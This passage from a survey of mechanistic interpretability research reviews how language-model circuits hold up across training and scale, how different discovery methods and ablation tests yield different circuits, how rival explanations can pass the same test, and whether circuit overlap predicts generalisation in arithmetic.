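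These results are compatible with those on word frequency, because adding a third person or asking about the eighth item might change what the model has to do, while using rarer words does not. The name-completion circuits that Franco and colleagues traced prompt by prompt also fall into groups by name order, which changes where the answer appears in the prompt.

### Model size and training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced the circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints from throughout their training on 300 billion tokens. The tasks were name completion, greater-than, subject–verb agreement and choosing a pronoun to match a name.

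The relevant types of attention head appeared at similar points during training in Pythia models of different sizes. Induction heads formed after about 2 billion tokens and name movers after 2 to 8 billion, around the time the models learned the tasks that use them. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, which may partly explain the similarity.

Individual heads did not always keep the same function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost that function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

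To check whether the *algorithm* had changed, Tigges and colleagues split name completion into three steps. At one step, for example, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers. For each step, they computed

score = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating every part that could affect that step

The scores stayed stable after the circuit had formed and were generally above 50%. Scores for the last step, where name movers and copy-suppression heads act on the output, were above 70%. This held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with some differences. For example, Pythia-160M doesn't use duplicate-token heads, and copy-suppression heads help with the task in Pythia but hurt performance in GPT-2 small.

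This is good evidence that a description in terms of head types can remain accurate when the particular heads change. However, the researchers selected the heads at each checkpoint by testing for the functions they expected, so the scores are stronger evidence that these functions still mattered than that no new mechanism had appeared alongside them. The models also come from one family, and the tasks are simple enough for small models to learn. Tigges and colleagues expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

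Circuits can also become less consistent from prompt to prompt during training. Li and Subramani found that in OLMo-2-1B, reuse of the same parts across prompts was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. This is consistent with the Pythia results, because a model can keep the same general algorithm while using more varied parts to carry it out.

Newer studies cover more families, but they mostly compare how circuits behave. The contrast between consistent blocks and specific neurons appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for completing repeated sequences transferred between all variants in all three models, but each model had at least one pair of name-completion variants with no transfer in either direction. These studies don't show that different families use the same algorithm. Xu's ablations in models with about a billion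 active parameters are a reason for caution, because the same type of head could be essential in one family and unhelpful in another.

### Different methods find different circuits

Changing the search method can alter the circuit found more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani compared circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size would share about 37% of their parts at the first overlap and 72% at the second. EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which makes its circuits similar across tasks and probably explains much of this difference.

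*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) tests six methods on name completion in GPT-2 small. The first three estimate effects from gradients, ACDC removes edges one by one, IBCircuit learns which parts to keep, and CD-T tracks how much of each activation is relevant to the prediction. The last column shows how many of 15 heads from the published circuit are among each method's top 15 parts.

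| Method | Patching score | Score with other parts set to zero | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T found a highly faithful circuit with none of the published heads among its top parts. Those parts include all twelve of the model's MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks in place when they tested the published circuit, so the two circuits partly describe different things. Seth and colleagues forced ACDC's circuit to a fixed size, so its low scores are not a fair measure of the method.

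A faithfulness score can depend heavily on the test used. The EAP-GP circuit scores 1.00 on one test and 0.22 on the other, although it contains more of the published heads than any other method's circuit. Miller and colleagues found that scores were also higher when more prompts were used to calculate average activations.

The choice of ablation arguably helps determine what the circuit has to do. In name completion, for example, replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar prompts keeps the information that a name comes next, whereas replacing them with zeros means the circuit has to work that out. With a different ablation, researchers might have found a different circuit and described a different algorithm.

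A circuit's accuracy can also depend on whether the test keeps only the circuit's own edges or every outgoing connection of its parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested both on the edges common to all five of their conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% with only those edges and about 97% with every outgoing connection. A circuit described as a few precise connections can therefore get most of its score from connections outside it.

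In 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests with explicit criteria for whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and as small as possible. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

### Several explanations that pass the same test

Better tests would still not guarantee a single answer. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it might check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first". Both methods give the same output for all four input combinations, so only examining the network's internal workings could show which one it uses.

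Méloux and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that examining a network's internal workings may not settle which explanation of its behaviour is correct. They trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations. Several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

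They found the same problem when they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. The usual test takes the part of the network that is supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables, replaces its activations with those from another run, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Several algorithms passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network.

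Bayat Makou and colleagues see their Pythia results as evidence that this problem extends beyond toy networks. Their results also make the problem look less serious, since the many circuits they found seem to be different selections from one mechanism. But they tested whether circuits are interchangeable, not whether two rival algorithms could both describe the mechanism, so they answer only part of the objection.

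One response is to require an explanation to pass several complementary tests, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also discusses. The adversarial test of Bushnaq and colleagues would probably exclude some rival circuits, because it also tries removing the parts outside the circuit only partially. A simpler precaution is to repeat the search and keep the edges found in most runs. This separates stable edges from those that a single search kept by chance, and it raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the Pythia models.

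### Predicting where a model generalises

Circuits would be more useful if they could show in advance where a model will fail. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed that a model which has learned a general method should use much the same circuit for all versions of a task. Sun gives every edge e an importance score instead of deciding whether it is in or out:

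c(e) = average of (loss without e − loss of the full model)

*Circuit stability* is the average rank correlation between these scores on different versions of the task. It is high if the same edges are the most important each time.

Sun divided addition into 64 versions by the number of digits in each operand and tested them in Gemma 2 2B. The circuits formed about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number. Accuracy also varied with which number was longer. The model solved 70% of problems that added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but 47% with the order reversed. Accuracy fell from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% when the second number had seven digits.

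Circuits should sometimes change with the input, as Sun's tests of Microsoft's phi-1.5 on logical expressions show. Parentheses don't affect the answer when an expression contains only "not", yet the model used different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", parentheses can change the answer, so a different circuit is appropriate. The model used different circuits for these expressions too, but its performance changed much less.

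The measure therefore cannot predict anything until a person knows which versions *should* share a method. These case studies also show that circuits and accuracy change together, but they do not show that unstable circuits cause the errors. Adding digits lengthens the prompt and makes the sum harder, and either change could affect which edges matter.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, made a broader test of prediction. They gave 13 models from six families the same 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and format, the researchers took the 1% of MLP units that most affected the answer and compared them with the units for sums in digits.

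| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models whose circuit for sums in English overlapped more with their circuit for sums in digits were better at the English sums. How much a model used the digit circuit on a worded sum also helped predict whether it would get that sum right, though it predicted failure better than success. When the model barely used the circuit, its answer was almost always wrong. When it did use the circuit, its answer was more likely to be right but still uncertain.

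The method works without the correct answers, because it traces what makes the model favour its own answer over the one it gives when plus and minus signs are swapped. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did at least as well as probes trained on sums written in digits. But a much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, matched it in English and did better in the other two languages. In Spanish, uncertainty explained 20.4% of the variation in which sums the model got right, and use of the circuit explained 5.3%.

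The circuit measure still added some information beyond uncertainty. de Varda and colleagues confirmed by patching that the units' causal effect also predicts success, but they did not work out what the units compute. Two formats could share units that merely represent numbers, so the overlap does not show that a model uses the same addition algorithm in both.
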